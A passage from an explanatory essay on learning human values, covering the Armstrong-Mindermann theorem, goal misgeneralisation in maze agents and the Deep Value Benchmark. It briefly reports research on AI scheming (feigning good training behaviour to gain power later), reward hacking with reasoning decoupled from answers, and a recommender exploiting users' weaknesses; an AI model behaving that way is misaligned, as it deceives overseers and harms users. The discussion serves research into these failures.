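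The size of the constant depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the sensible account of Vera and every rival account takes a million symbols. Armstrong and Mindermann rule this out by requiring a "reasonable" language, in which simple operations such as reversing a sign have short programs. They concede that nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable. The restriction still seems fair here, because whoever designed such a language would already have to know what Vera wants.

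Even a small difference in length can matter, because the usual simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for each extra bit. An advantage of 20 bits gives odds of about a million to one. If the sensible pair were the shortest, Occam's razor might favor it. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also need the sensible pair to be considerably longer than the shortest, which they conjecture but do not prove.

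Armstrong and Mindermann mainly argue that a sensible account must describe people's errors in great detail. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible account has to specify the size of this bias for each good and each person, whereas the degenerate pairs treat no behaviour as biased or all of it as equally perverse. They add that judgments of what is rational vary between cultures, and even within one person, and that centuries of work have produced no simple method for inferring what people want from their behaviour.

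This shows that the sensible pair is complicated, but so is Vera's behaviour, and the conjecture is about the difference in complexity between them. If her brain represents a goal and searches for moves that serve it, the shortest program for her behaviour might do the same. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because they would have to reconstruct that behaviour first.

Sign reversal is harder to rule out by simplicity, because "Choose the highest-scoring move, where winning scores 1" and "choose the lowest-scoring move, where winning scores −1" are about equally long in any ordinary language. Almost everyone would accept the further assumption that people tend to pursue what they want, but it doesn't follow from simplicity, and it leaves open which of Vera's individual moves were mistakes.

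### Where the theorem applies

A system that just has to predict or copy Vera needs only π, so the theorem does not affect it. Much actual training is of this kind, such as fine-tuning a chatbot to reproduce approved answers. But a perfect copy of Vera also repeats her mistakes, such as giving away her queen. Separating what people want from their errors matters when they hope an AI will do better than they would.

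Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, illustrate the difference with simulated users of a video service. Whether a user finished a video depended equally on how well it matched their tastes and on how well its tricks, such as cliffhangers, worked on them. A recommender that knew both and tried to get videos watched to the end had about 77% of them finished. Its users scored −2.4 on average, meaning they were worse off than if they had done something else. A recommender that chose only by taste had about 46% of its videos finished, and its users scored about +3. Gorman and Armstrong could tell tastes from weaknesses because they had built both into the users, but a recommender serving real users would have only the viewing record.

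Reward models trained on comparisons avoid the problem by assuming a planner. The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that raters usually pick the option they value more, so the model learns any consistent mistake as a preference. The theorem also limits what anyone could learn from choices about unfamiliar options. A developer who knew what every person would choose when offered every new technology would still not know which choices were mistakes.

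Yet people interpret each other all the time, and often agree. Vera's friends have no doubt that she wanted to win. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about what others want and how they go wrong, beyond what observation and a preference for simplicity provide. This is plausible, since people have similar brains and can imagine themselves at the board. It also suggests that shared assumptions work best for motives people already recognise, and may lead to no clear conclusion about a choice that no one has faced.

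### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

Armstrong and Mindermann's remedy is to build in *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as reasonable behaviour. One example is that players who groan after losing a queen didn't mean to lose it. Gorman and Armstrong's examples include the assumptions that someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and that moral values outweigh matters of taste. They add that some assumptions may concern how preferences should extend to new and unexpected situations. A complete list would be far too long to write by hand, so they expect developers to try some assumptions, see how the AI behaves, and revise.

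Stuart Armstrong (2020), in *Learning human preferences*, describes an optimistic scenario in which a few labelled examples of preferences, beliefs and biases teach an AI roughly what these categories mean. It could then learn the rest from novels and psychology papers. Without those examples, the AI could treat everything people have written as more behaviour to predict. In his pessimistic scenario, the categories are too entangled for a few examples to separate them. Some biases resemble tastes more than they resemble other biases, so an AI that sorted the labelled examples correctly would still go wrong on new ones. Experiments on how learners generalise can help to show which scenario is closer to the truth.

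Examining how a person's brain makes decisions could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker. She may want money and think her cards are probably good enough to win. Or she may want to flatter her opponent Bob by losing to him, and infer from his confidence that he has the better hand. If Alice were a computer program, the code might show whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above 50% or below it. But someone would have to know that the relevant variable represents that chance, and the parts of a brain aren't labeled with what they represent.

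Other researchers add different information or assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts the theorem and uses cases where the rewards are already known to learn how rewards lead to behaviour. This works to the extent that people make similar mistakes in the new cases. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) considers demonstrators who neglect some features of a task, so that their behaviour reveals little about those features. The robot describes in words what it thinks the person wants, so the person can correct it.

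Economists face a similar problem with beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that researchers cannot infer what people want, what they believe and how heavily they discount the future all from choices alone. Researchers can make progress by assuming that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. They can also infer the beliefs by assuming the reward, for example that a player who is serving wants to win the game. But assuming the reward in Vera's case would mean assuming what is in dispute.

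Experiments can sometimes reveal whether a user is biased. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) shows that a biased user and an unbiased user with different rewards can be impossible to tell apart, however long a system watches them. If the bias depends on the user's beliefs, as when people read new evidence as confirming what they already think, the system can reveal it by withholding rewards for a time. Such interventions can fail when the bias is a fixed distortion. Both results assume that the researchers know what form the bias takes.

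### Inferring values from other values

Bayesian theory of mind expresses these assumptions as probabilities. A model starts with estimates of what a person might want and believe, assumes that they act fairly sensibly on both, and updates the estimates as it observes their actions. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of Ben, who takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have picked up the wrong can. Earlier evidence that Ben hates anchovies makes the mistake more likely.

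De Font-Reaulx is mainly concerned with values that people never get a chance to act on. You can be confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight, though you have never seen this person near a scorpion. You infer it from other things that the cousin almost certainly values, such as health. De Font-Reaulx proposes that an AI could do the same with a formula for the value of an outcome o:

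V(o) = r(o) + the sum of Impact(o, x) over every outcome x that o affects

Here r(o) is what o is worth to the person in itself, and Impact(o, x) is how much o changes the expected value of x, given the person's beliefs. Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccine would cut her risk from 30% to 10%. The vaccine raises her expected value from −30 to −10, so it is worth 20 to her, even if nobody has ever offered her one.

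People's views on many unfamiliar options can be inferred from their views on the options' effects. No one has lived through a large asteroid impact in a modern city, but its effects would include death, injury and homelessness, and people's views on those are well known. This answers part of the worry about novelty without requiring new feedback.

But the formula can't determine r. When a doctor erases a memory, the patient's comfort and wishes conflict. If the two always went together before, earlier behaviour may reveal only their combined value, leaving no separate values from which to infer the value of erasing the memory. Coherence among values doesn't determine their sign either. If we reverse the sign of every r, the formula reverses every V, so Miriam wants the flu and therefore wants to avoid the vaccine. When she goes to get her shot, we can rule this out only by assuming that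 she acts sensibly.

False beliefs raise another difficulty, which de Font-Reaulx leaves open. Suppose a man values smoking only because he thinks it is harmless. An AI could help him get what he wants now or what he would want if he knew the facts. The formula can calculate both values, but it doesn't determine which one the AI should serve.

### People who are still learning what they like

People also make poor choices because they haven't yet found out what they enjoy. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who watches such a person, for example a viewer trying different kinds of film. What the observer can infer about the viewer's preferences depends on how the viewer learns.

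If an observer knows only that the viewer's average loss from bad choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can identify a good choice but not much more. Someone who always watches thrillers may dislike everything else or may like all genres equally. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that assigning a reward of 1 to whatever the viewer watched last and 0 to everything else leads to choices nearly as good as the viewer's own. This very crude guess is close to the greedy reward in the table above. It is good enough for recommending another thriller, but it doesn't help an observer decide what to offer when there are no thrillers left.

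The observer learns more if the viewer chooses each option with probability proportional to the exponential of its value, so that they choose better options more often but still sometimes pick worse ones. If someone settles into watching thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and westerns 10%, the observer can use the ratios to calculate how far apart the genres are in value. At the simplest setting of the formula, thrillers score 0.69 above comedies, and comedies score 1.10 above westerns. But the guarantee applies only after the viewer has tried every option at least once. The method gives no finite score for a genre the viewer has never watched, so the observer can't use it to estimate how much they would like something new.

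### From "is" to "ought"

Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of a problem raised by David Hume, who argued that no set of facts about what *is* the case logically implies what *ought* to be the case. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) uses Hume's point to argue more broadly that no method which optimises a formal representation of values can by itself keep an AI aligned as it becomes more capable and meets new situations. Spizzirri argues that preference data record what people chose, and that no amount of such data settles what they ought to choose.

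The argument conflates the gap between Vera's behaviour and what she wants with the gap between what she wants and what an AI ought to do about it. Only the second is Hume's gap between is and ought, because Vera's wishes are facts about her psychology. Spizzirri notes that someone who picks option A over option B may be expressing a deep commitment, following a whim, conforming to others or misunderstanding the options. These are all factual explanations, and given modest assumptions, further evidence can help distinguish them. For example, if a rater changes her answer once someone explains the options, she had probably misunderstood them.

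Hume's gap remains, but a developer can cross it by adopting a moral premise, such as "the AI should help people get what they would want if they were well informed". The premise may be wrong, and data can't prove it right. Spizzirri replies that assuming a framework only moves the problem elsewhere, particularly if the framework assumes that each person's values form a single consistent ranking. This is a fair objection to assuming a single ranking, since some values may have no common measure, but it is weaker against moral premises in general, because every approach needs one. Spizzirri prefers AI systems that develop values through interaction, somewhat as children do, but values developed this way aren't necessarily good.

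Spizzirri's examples of concepts that split are more troubling for value learning. When developers train an assistant to get users' consent, "consent" may mean only that the user says yes. Later the assistant becomes part of users' lives, and their emotional trust in it leads them to agree to things they would otherwise refuse. Explicit approval then no longer coincides with unmanipulated choice, as it once did. Spizzirri concludes that new preference data won't fix this, because people express their preferences in the old vocabulary. That goes too far, since people can notice such a split, as Spizzirri did, and give feedback about it. But someone has to notice it first, and a value model may have to act before then.

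## Which goals maze-trained agents pursue with new objects

When two features that occurred together in training appear separately, a value model's response depends on its inductive bias. According to a popular argument, the result will usually be bad, because many goals would produce good behaviour in training but very few of them are the one the developers intended, so training will probably produce one of the others.

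### Counting the goals that fit

The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligence, gives the example of an AI trained to paint a barn red. The AI might come to prefer smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks from the owner. Any of these preferences would get the barn painted, but they would lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) discusses a more sinister version, in which an AI performs well in training so that it can gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give an AI a reason to do this, whereas the goals that would lead it to perform well sincerely are much more specific. Carlsmith puts the chance of such scheming at about 25% for goal-directed AIs that are capable of it and trained by standard methods. He also warns that counting the goals of each kind can mislead if it ignores how strongly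 training selects among them.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, consider functions that turn each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range. If we know only that 4 goes to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, exactly 19^16 functions fit, or about 288 quintillion. Equal numbers of them send 0 to each of the 19 possible answers. One sends every number to itself, so 0 goes to 0, as most people would guess. Another, the remainder when x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) is divided by 19, fits equally well but sends 0 to 9. A learner that treated all the fitting functions as equally likely would therefore learn nothing about 0 from the three known values. Earlier problems couldn't give it better starting assumptions either, because the same counting argument applies to predicting what the next problem will be like.

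Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that this reasoning would also show that neural networks never generalise. In one experiment they cite, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible sums. It generalised to new sums even though the number of functions that fit those examples has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of those functions get most other sums wrong.

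Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data, though training doesn't pick at random from everything that fits. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do badly on new data. These networks fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored under 53% on a test where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%, even though many of the bad solutions lay close to the path it took.

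Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which gives every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The principle gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities, as with the weightings of pleasure and consent. *Counting arguments in AI safety* illustrates this with the mathematician Joseph Bertrand's puzzle about the chance that a random straight line across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle with its corners on the circle. The chance is 1/3 if we pick the line's two ends at random on the circle, 1/2 if we pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle.

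One reader of that post objected that goals friendly to humans would occupy a tiny share of the possibilities under almost any way of dividing them. The post's author replied that only a tiny fraction of the possible sets of DNA that would produce a creature at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution readily produces legs. The author still accepts that counting provides some evidence, but less of it the further the count is from how developers train these systems. This seems right, because a count can show that the data leave room for unintended goals without showing how likely training is to produce one.

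### Simple for a network

The best-supported explanation of why networks generalise is that they favour simple functions. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2023) tests this on functions that take seven yes-or-no inputs and return yes or no. There are 2^128 such functions. The researchers set an untrained network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which function it computed each time.

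Each extra bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions but also halves the chance that a random network computes any particular one of them, so the two effects roughly cancel. Simple functions as a group therefore turned up about as often as complex ones, whereas a uniform draw from all the functions would almost never have produced a simple one. The bias toward simple functions depended on the settings. When the researchers drew the weights from a distribution eight times as wide, most of the random networks computed complex functions.

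The counting argument goes wrong partly because it counts functions, while training searches through settings of a network's weights, and many settings compute the same simple function. In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one reader makes a similar point about computer programs. Only one straight line may fit a set of points, but endless programs draw that line, including the shortest one with any amount of useless text added.

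This explains why a network trained on sums learns to add, but it gives much less reason to expect a network trained on human choices to learn what people value. Belrose and Pope argue that deep learning must be biased towards generalising as humans want, since otherwise nobody would pay for it. Another commenter replies that a network's bias can't depend on what people want. Developers have become fairly good at guessing how a network will generalise, and they collect different data when it goes wrong. This explanation accounts for deep learning's commercial success just as well, but it applies only where someone can see that the network has gone wrong.

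Simplicity also depends on the language of description, as it did for the explanations of Vera's chess. Ebtekar and colleagues add that any set of preferences among hypotheses amounts to a preference for short descriptions in some language. For example, people find "round down to the nearest ten" simple, but a learner that prefers low powers of x would do terribly on it.

Small changes to a network's design can change what it learns easily. In *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained over 6,000 small language models after replacing the fixed functions that transform signals inside them with functions specified by just 128 numbers. Models with functions tuned to a dataset learned it better than the standard design, but those tuned to mathematics did worse than the standard design on English and computer code. Their earlier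 *Can Transformers Really Do It All* (2026) found that such changes also helped models copy sequences longer than any they had trained on. Neither study concerns values, but they make it hard to believe that one natural standard of simplicity guides all networks, let alone one that matches human intentions.

### Running past the coin

A learner can stay skilled in new situations and still pursue the wrong goal, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*. The classic example comes from 2022, when Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple video game, on levels where a coin always lay at the far end. When they moved the coin, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, often without collecting the coin.

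"Get the coin" and "run to the end" are both simple goals, so a general preference for simplicity doesn't determine which one the agent learns. Putting the coin in random places in a few percent of the training levels largely fixed the problem. Astronomically many strange goals would also fit those mixed levels, but the agent didn't learn any of them. Similarly, AI 2027's *AI Goals Forecast* notes that the vast majority of goals a future AI could have fall outside the main categories it considers, such as the goals developers intended or close proxies for them. It adds that it is hard to tell a plausible story about why an AI would develop most of these other goals, and that inductive biases may favour the more obvious candidates.

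This suggests that a developer should worry less about the quintillions of bizarre goals than about the few simple ones. Developers can also look for the simple ones during training. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) compares training for the best average result with training to minimise the worst expected regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best possible reward. Suppose the coin is away from its usual place in one level out of a thousand. An agent that ignores the coin loses almost nothing on average but does very badly on that level. The paper proves that an agent trained to come close to the best average can still misgeneralise in this way, while one that comes close to minimising the worst regret can't. In experiments with simple grid worlds, existing regret-based methods were more robust, though they didn't always find the ideal policy. The approach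 needs levels in which the two goals conflict. It also needs a reward that scores those levels correctly, and no such reward exists for an option nobody has evaluated.

*Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports a similar effect in language models. All the training data were correct, but the reward was confounded with the position of the answer, and the models' reasoning diverged from the options they selected.

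### Red things or crosses

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) examined choices that had no intended answer, unlike in CoinRun, where the agent was supposed to get the coin. Brown and Young trained agents to find an object in a maze, an 8×8 grid in which each square had a one-in-five chance of being a wall. The agent saw the maze as a small colour picture. It lost 0.1 points for each step and gained 1 point for reaching the object. The object was a black, red or blue cross, plus, diamond or ring. The maze changed every time, but the object stayed the same for 3 million steps of training.

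An agent that sees only a red cross in training would get the same reward whether its goal was to reach red things, crosses, or any object at all. As with pleasure and consent, more training of the same kind can't separate these goals.

Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 objects. They then trained copies of each agent a second time, with one of the eight red or black objects as the new goal. This produced 96 more agents, for a total of 108. They placed each agent in mazes that contained two objects, chosen from 24 that included a new colour, green, and two new shapes. Each agent faced each of the 276 possible pairs 100 times. An agent counts as preferring the object in a pair that it reaches first more often.

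Training did not require these preferences to be orderly. An agent could have wandered about, or preferred a red ring to a blue cross, a blue cross to a green plus, and a green plus to a red ring. To test whether the preferences were orderly, Brown and Young gave each object a single score, using a version of the Bradley-Terry formula. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's pairs and used them to predict the remaining quarter. On average across 298 agents, the predictions were correct for 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. These agents included 190 that had a second, worthless object in the maze during at least part of their training.

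So 24 numbers describe most of what an agent does with 276 pairs. This doesn't show that the network contains anything like a list of goals, because an agent that moved towards whatever most strongly activated its shape detectors would also pass this test. That would not trouble Belrose and Pope, who think that talk of an AI's goals is only a way of describing its behaviour. They discuss Jerry Fodor's example of a frog that snaps at flies, which are also little black dots. In their view, there is no further fact about whether the frog is aiming at flies or at little black dots, and training only has to produce the right behaviour in the situations an AI is likely to meet. They leave open which learned patterns determine behaviour in unfamiliar situations, which is what the maze experiments measure.

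In general, shape mattered more than colour. Crosses had the strongest influence and black had the weakest, perhaps because the walls were also black. But the preference varied with the training object. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red things, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red things and only weakly preferred diamonds. In both cases, the training data supported colour and shape equally.

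Agents kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained first on a red object of another shape and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Reversing the order of training could therefore change an agent's preferences considerably when the goals shared a feature, but Brown and Young saw no strong effect of order when the goals had nothing in common.

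### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young also tried to predict an agent's preferences from a description of its training, without looking at the agent. Their method, which they call *latent policy gradients*, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden variables and simulates how training would change them. These variables determine a value for each colour and shape, and the value of an object, v, is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. If objects a and b are in the maze, the predicted chance that the agent reaches a first is

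P(a) = e^v(a) / (e^v(a) + e^v(b) + 1)

The 1 stands for the possibility that the agent reaches neither object. When the maze contains only the goal, the formula reduces to σ(v), the same curve that links scores to choices in a reward model.

The simulation then raises the chance of reaching the goal in small steps, as real training does. Each step increases the values of the goal's features, some faster than others. The process also includes a small bonus for unpredictable behaviour, so it stops adding value when the goal's value reaches a fixed target. In the version that best fits the data, this target is about 1.43, at which the agent reaches the goal roughly 81% of the time.

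A simplified example shows why the order of training matters. In the fitted model, the learning speeds of red, cross and diamond are about 4.5, 8.9 and 3.5, rounded here to a ratio of 1 to 2 to 1. Assume that the target is 12 points, every value starts at zero, and there are no other links between features. Training first on a red cross gives red 4 points and cross 8. Training first on a red diamond instead gives red and diamond 6 each. If the red cross comes next, red already supplies 6 of its 12 points, and the other 6 are split 2 to red and 4 to cross, which leaves red at 8 and cross at 4.

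| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond | Choice between a blue cross and a blue diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 4 | 8 | 0 | Blue cross |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 8 | 4 | 6 | Blue diamond |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 8 | 8 | 4 | Blue cross |

The last two agents trained on the same two objects, and both give each of those objects a value of at least 12. Both would perform well if a developer tested them on the training objects. They value the blue cross and the blue diamond differently only because they trained on the red ones in a different order.

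Brown and Young took inspiration from the Rescorla-Wagner model of how animals learn associations, which predicts a similar pattern called blocking. If a rat has learned that a tone means food, and a light then starts to appear with the tone, the rat learns little about the light because the tone already predicts the food.

The full method also allows training on one feature to change the value of another. In the fitted model, for instance, training on diamonds makes circles more attractive, and training on crosses makes rings less attractive. This requires 57 adjustable numbers, shared by all 298 agents.

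The method predicted the preferred object correctly in 87.71% of pairs, leaving out near-ties. This is less impressive than it sounds, because Brown and Young had fitted the 57 numbers to the same data. The figure also falls to 79.03% if we exclude runs in which the agent reached neither object. Brown and Young ran a stricter test by predicting the behavior of agents whose training histories they had not used for fitting. On their measure of error, where lower is better, treating all three outcomes as equally likely scores 0.368. Their method scored 0.151 on the data used for fitting and 0.153 on the new training histories, so it had hardly overfitted.

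It could also predict the results of a kind of training absent from the fitting data. When Brown and Young fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, its error on agents with two stages was 0.185, about half the error from equal guessing. A version based only on the last stage had an error of 0.264. Developers who test a model only against its latest training objective would similarly overlook the effects of earlier training.

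The evidence that order matters is weaker than the individual examples suggest. A version of the method that treated both stages as simultaneous did almost as well across the whole dataset. Its error was 0.153, against 0.151 for the original method, and it got 87.10% of preferences right. Brown and Young conclude that order has a real effect but accounts for a fairly small part of the differences between agents. What an agent has trained on matters a great deal, and the order matters mainly when the goals overlap.

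### Answers that nobody chose

These agents had definite preferences about objects they had never seen, and those preferences followed from their training in a partly predictable way. This counts against the idea that a network might do anything at all outside its training data. Crosses mattered more than red because of how this kind of network processes images, the colour of the walls and each agent's history, not because anyone decided they should. There was also no right answer, since nobody had a view on whether an agent trained to find a red cross ought to prefer a blue cross or a red ring. If the options were ways of treating people, the network would still produce a ranking, and its consistency would not be evidence that anyone would endorse it.

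Predicting the ranking is still useful because developers who dislike the prediction can change the training. For example, they can add a distractor, such as a red ring that earns nothing, while the agent learns to find the red cross. Going to red objects then no longer works reliably, so the agent has a reason to learn about shape. When Brown and Young fitted their method only to agents trained without distractors, its error on agents trained with them was about 0.154, close to the 0.151 it scored when fitted and tested on the full dataset. Developers still have to know that colour and shape are separate features and decide which one they care about.

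It is unclear how far the results extend, because all the agents used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one type of maze. Image-processing networks of this kind were already known to favour shape over colour, and a different design might reverse that. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, so they couldn't measure how much its preferences depend on the random start. They argue that the large number of similar training histories partly makes up for this. Much longer training might also weaken the influence of the most noticeable features.

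The agents also began with random weights, whereas a language model has been pretrained on a great deal of human writing before its later training starts. This could make its extrapolations much closer to what people intend, or at least harder to predict from the later training alone. The method also relied on a complete list of features, which was available because Brown and Young had built every object from one colour and one shape. It needed thousands of observed choices to estimate how quickly agents learn about each feature, and it could make predictions only about colours that appeared in those choices. Green was one of them, although no agent had been trained to find green objects.

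## Separating values from surface features in a user's choices

Unlike the maze agents, a language model has read a great deal about what people care about before it sees any particular person's choices. Even so, when those choices fit both a moral value and a superficial feature, the nine language models tested in *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) usually followed the superficial feature.

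The motivating example is a healthcare assistant that learns from a patient's choices. The patient keeps picking doctors who take time to explain the treatment options, and these doctors all happen to work in family medicine. The assistant could infer that the patient wants either good explanations or family doctors. The difference matters when the patient needs a specialist.

### Confounding two features, then separating them

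Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023) had already used the same method on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*. The method uses two rules for labelling texts, h₁ and h₂. Both rules give the same label to every example shown to the model (h₁(x) = h₂(x)), so the examples support them equally, but they give different labels to every test case (h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x)). If there are only two possible labels, each answer agrees with exactly one rule, and the shares of answers that agree with each rule add up to 1.

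For instance, GPT-3's prompt contained positive film reviews labelled 1 and negative restaurant reviews labelled 0, and the model then had to label positive restaurant reviews. It strongly favoured labelling by sentiment (1) over labelling by topic (0). This was in-context learning, so the model's weights did not change.

Ashkinaze and colleagues also put their examples in the prompt. In these examples, the user always prefers an option with value v₁ and surface feature s₁ to one with v₂ and s₂. The model must then predict the user's choice between (v₁, s₂) and (v₂, s₁). The score is the share of questions on which it predicts (v₁, s₂), the option with the user's usual value, so always following the value scores 100% and always following the surface feature scores 0%. A score of 50% could come from guessing, or from following the value half the time and the surface feature half the time.

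### Choosing the values and features

Following the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, Ashkinaze and colleagues treat a deep value as something a person wants to want on reflection, such as being just, and a shallow preference as something a person happens to want, such as blue sweets rather than red ones.

Six of Ashkinaze and colleagues' 11 values come from W. D. Ross, who argued in 1930 that people have several basic duties that can conflict. The six are beneficence, fidelity, justice, non-maleficence (not harming others), reparation and self-improvement. The researchers rewrote them as duties of an AI agent and left out Ross's duty of gratitude because it was unclear what a grateful assistant would do differently. The other five are the social values in Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory of basic values: security, conformity, tradition, universalism (here, concern for everyone's welfare)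 and benevolence (here, concern for the assistant's own users).

Ashkinaze and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to generate pairs of opposite surface features, such as formal and informal forms of address. Removing duplicates left 38 pairs. Crowdworkers rated how shallow each pair was, how widely it applied, and whether people would be evenly split between the two sides. The researchers discarded pairs rated deep on average, then kept the 20 that did best on the other two measures.

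The test questions cover eight settings, including law, healthcare and finance, taken from a list of AI assistant start-ups. Typical work activities for each setting came from a US government database of occupations. Each setting has 50 sampled combinations of values and features, for a total of 400. Each combination has ten test questions at each of three prompt lengths (5, 20 or 40 examples), which makes 12,000 questions.

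### One user's legal assistant

A published sample item has only four examples. In it, a user called user3760 is choosing between AI legal assistants that combine the features as follows.

| | Regular updates | Updates only when necessary |
|---|---|---|
| **Prevents harm** | The user's choice in all four examples | Test option A |
| **Corrects past errors** | Test option B | The option the user turned down in all four examples |

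A model that predicts option A follows the value, and one that predicts option B follows the surface feature.

In this item, the value of avoiding harm overlaps with the surface feature of regular updates. At least two of the four examples present regular updates as a way to prevent problems, so a user who wants to avoid harm has a reason to want updates too. Option B also involves resolving potential errors in the legal team's messages, which could prevent harm. The surface feature is easier to spot than the value, because the instructions for writing the options banned naming the values but not the surface features.

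People could recognise the values when they knew what to look for. In one check, crowdworkers learned which of two values a user preferred and predicted the matching choice in 91% of 200 trials. In another, they learned which two combinations the options represented and matched the options to those combinations correctly in 98% of 210 trials.

### Scores below one half

Across all the questions, the models followed the value 30% of the time. Ashkinaze and colleagues tried two other prompts on a sample of 1,302 questions. In one, they asked the model for a 50-word rationale before its answer. In the other, they told it to follow the user's underlying values wherever these conflicted with shallow preferences.

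| Model | Ordinary prompt | Rationale first | Told to follow values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 40% | 37% | 44% |
| Llama 3 8B | 37% | 30% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35% | 21% | 38% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 34% | 30% | 37% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 23% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 20% | 29% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24% | 19% | 30% |
| Llama 3 70B | 24% | 23% | 25% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 23% | 21% | 27% |

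Larger models did slightly worse overall, but the smaller model scored higher in only three of the five comparisons between models of the same family, and Gemini 2.0 Flash beat its smaller version by six points. Results depended more on the value than on the setting. Models followed tradition 51% of the time and universalism 42% of the time, and they did worst on fidelity and self-improvement.

Adding examples barely changed the score, which was 31% with the shortest prompts and 30% with 20 or 40 examples. This is unsurprising, since each added example fits both explanations, as in the calculation about pleasure and consent. Examples that rule out one explanation are more useful. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) compared ambiguous examples with ones that pointed to a single rule. Models did better with the unambiguous examples, and the gap generally widened as the number of examples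 increased.

Some of the preference for surface features may not come from the user's choices. The published procedure for building the questions reverses which value the user prefers, but lists each pair of surface features in only one order. If a model favors regular updates over rare ones whatever the user chose, its score will fall. Ashkinaze and colleagues looked for evenly balanced pairs, but fewer than a quarter of the ratings of the candidate pairs predicted an even split. Running the test questions without any examples would show how much such preferences affect the scores.

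### Why instructions helped so little

With the ordinary prompt, a low score reflects a bias rather than an error of logic, because the examples support the value no more than they support the surface feature. The instruction to follow underlying values specifies which kind of explanation to use, but it raised the average score only to 33%.

Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that models struggle to infer which value lies behind a user's choices. When told which value the user preferred, the models predicted the matching choice 95% of the time. The LessWrong post *do llms learn our preferences or just our behaviors* concludes that models can represent values but don't learn to express them in this setup. But the models scored 95% on questions that didn't include past choices favouring a competing surface feature. The result shows that models can recognise a value in an option, but not whether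 they would follow it when such choices are included.

A model may also identify a rule and fail to use it. *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026) studied models that answer questions about images, using examples meant to teach them which of several objects to attend to. When the rule was to attend to the top object or the bottom one, Gemma-4-12B usually named the rule correctly but still answered according to the bottom object, even when the examples favoured the top one.

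The instruction was also vague. It never named the value, and wanting to stay informed could reasonably count as one of user3760's underlying values. Si and colleagues gave more specific instructions, such as labeling reviews by their punctuation. These raised the instruction-trained GPT-3's use of the less natural feature from about 31% to 55% on average, but worked poorly where the model's original bias was strong.

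The results are also evidence against a general bias toward superficial features. Both versions of GPT-3 relied on sentiment more than on length or punctuation. In tasks about pairs of texts, however, the original version tended to rely on shallow cues such as shared words, while the instruction-trained version relied on meaning. Sentiment is usually obvious in a review, whereas the difference between preventing harm and correcting errors is subtle. How easily a model can detect a feature may therefore matter more than whether the feature is superficial.

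### Whether the value is the right answer

The question in the prompt, what the user would be more likely to choose, is about behaviour. People's choices often depend on surface features. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) estimates that 16% of users give no weight to judged accuracy when choosing between AI responses. If two responses differed only in their accuracy scores, a user with average tastes would pick one with a perfect score over one that scored 7 out of 10 only 57% of the time. Someone who has chosen regular updates 40 times may well choose them again.

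Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value isn't always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the raw scores. Predicting the value is easier to justify if the assistant's job is to give users what they would endorse on reflection. But that view of the assistant's job is a normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe, and the examples don't supply it.

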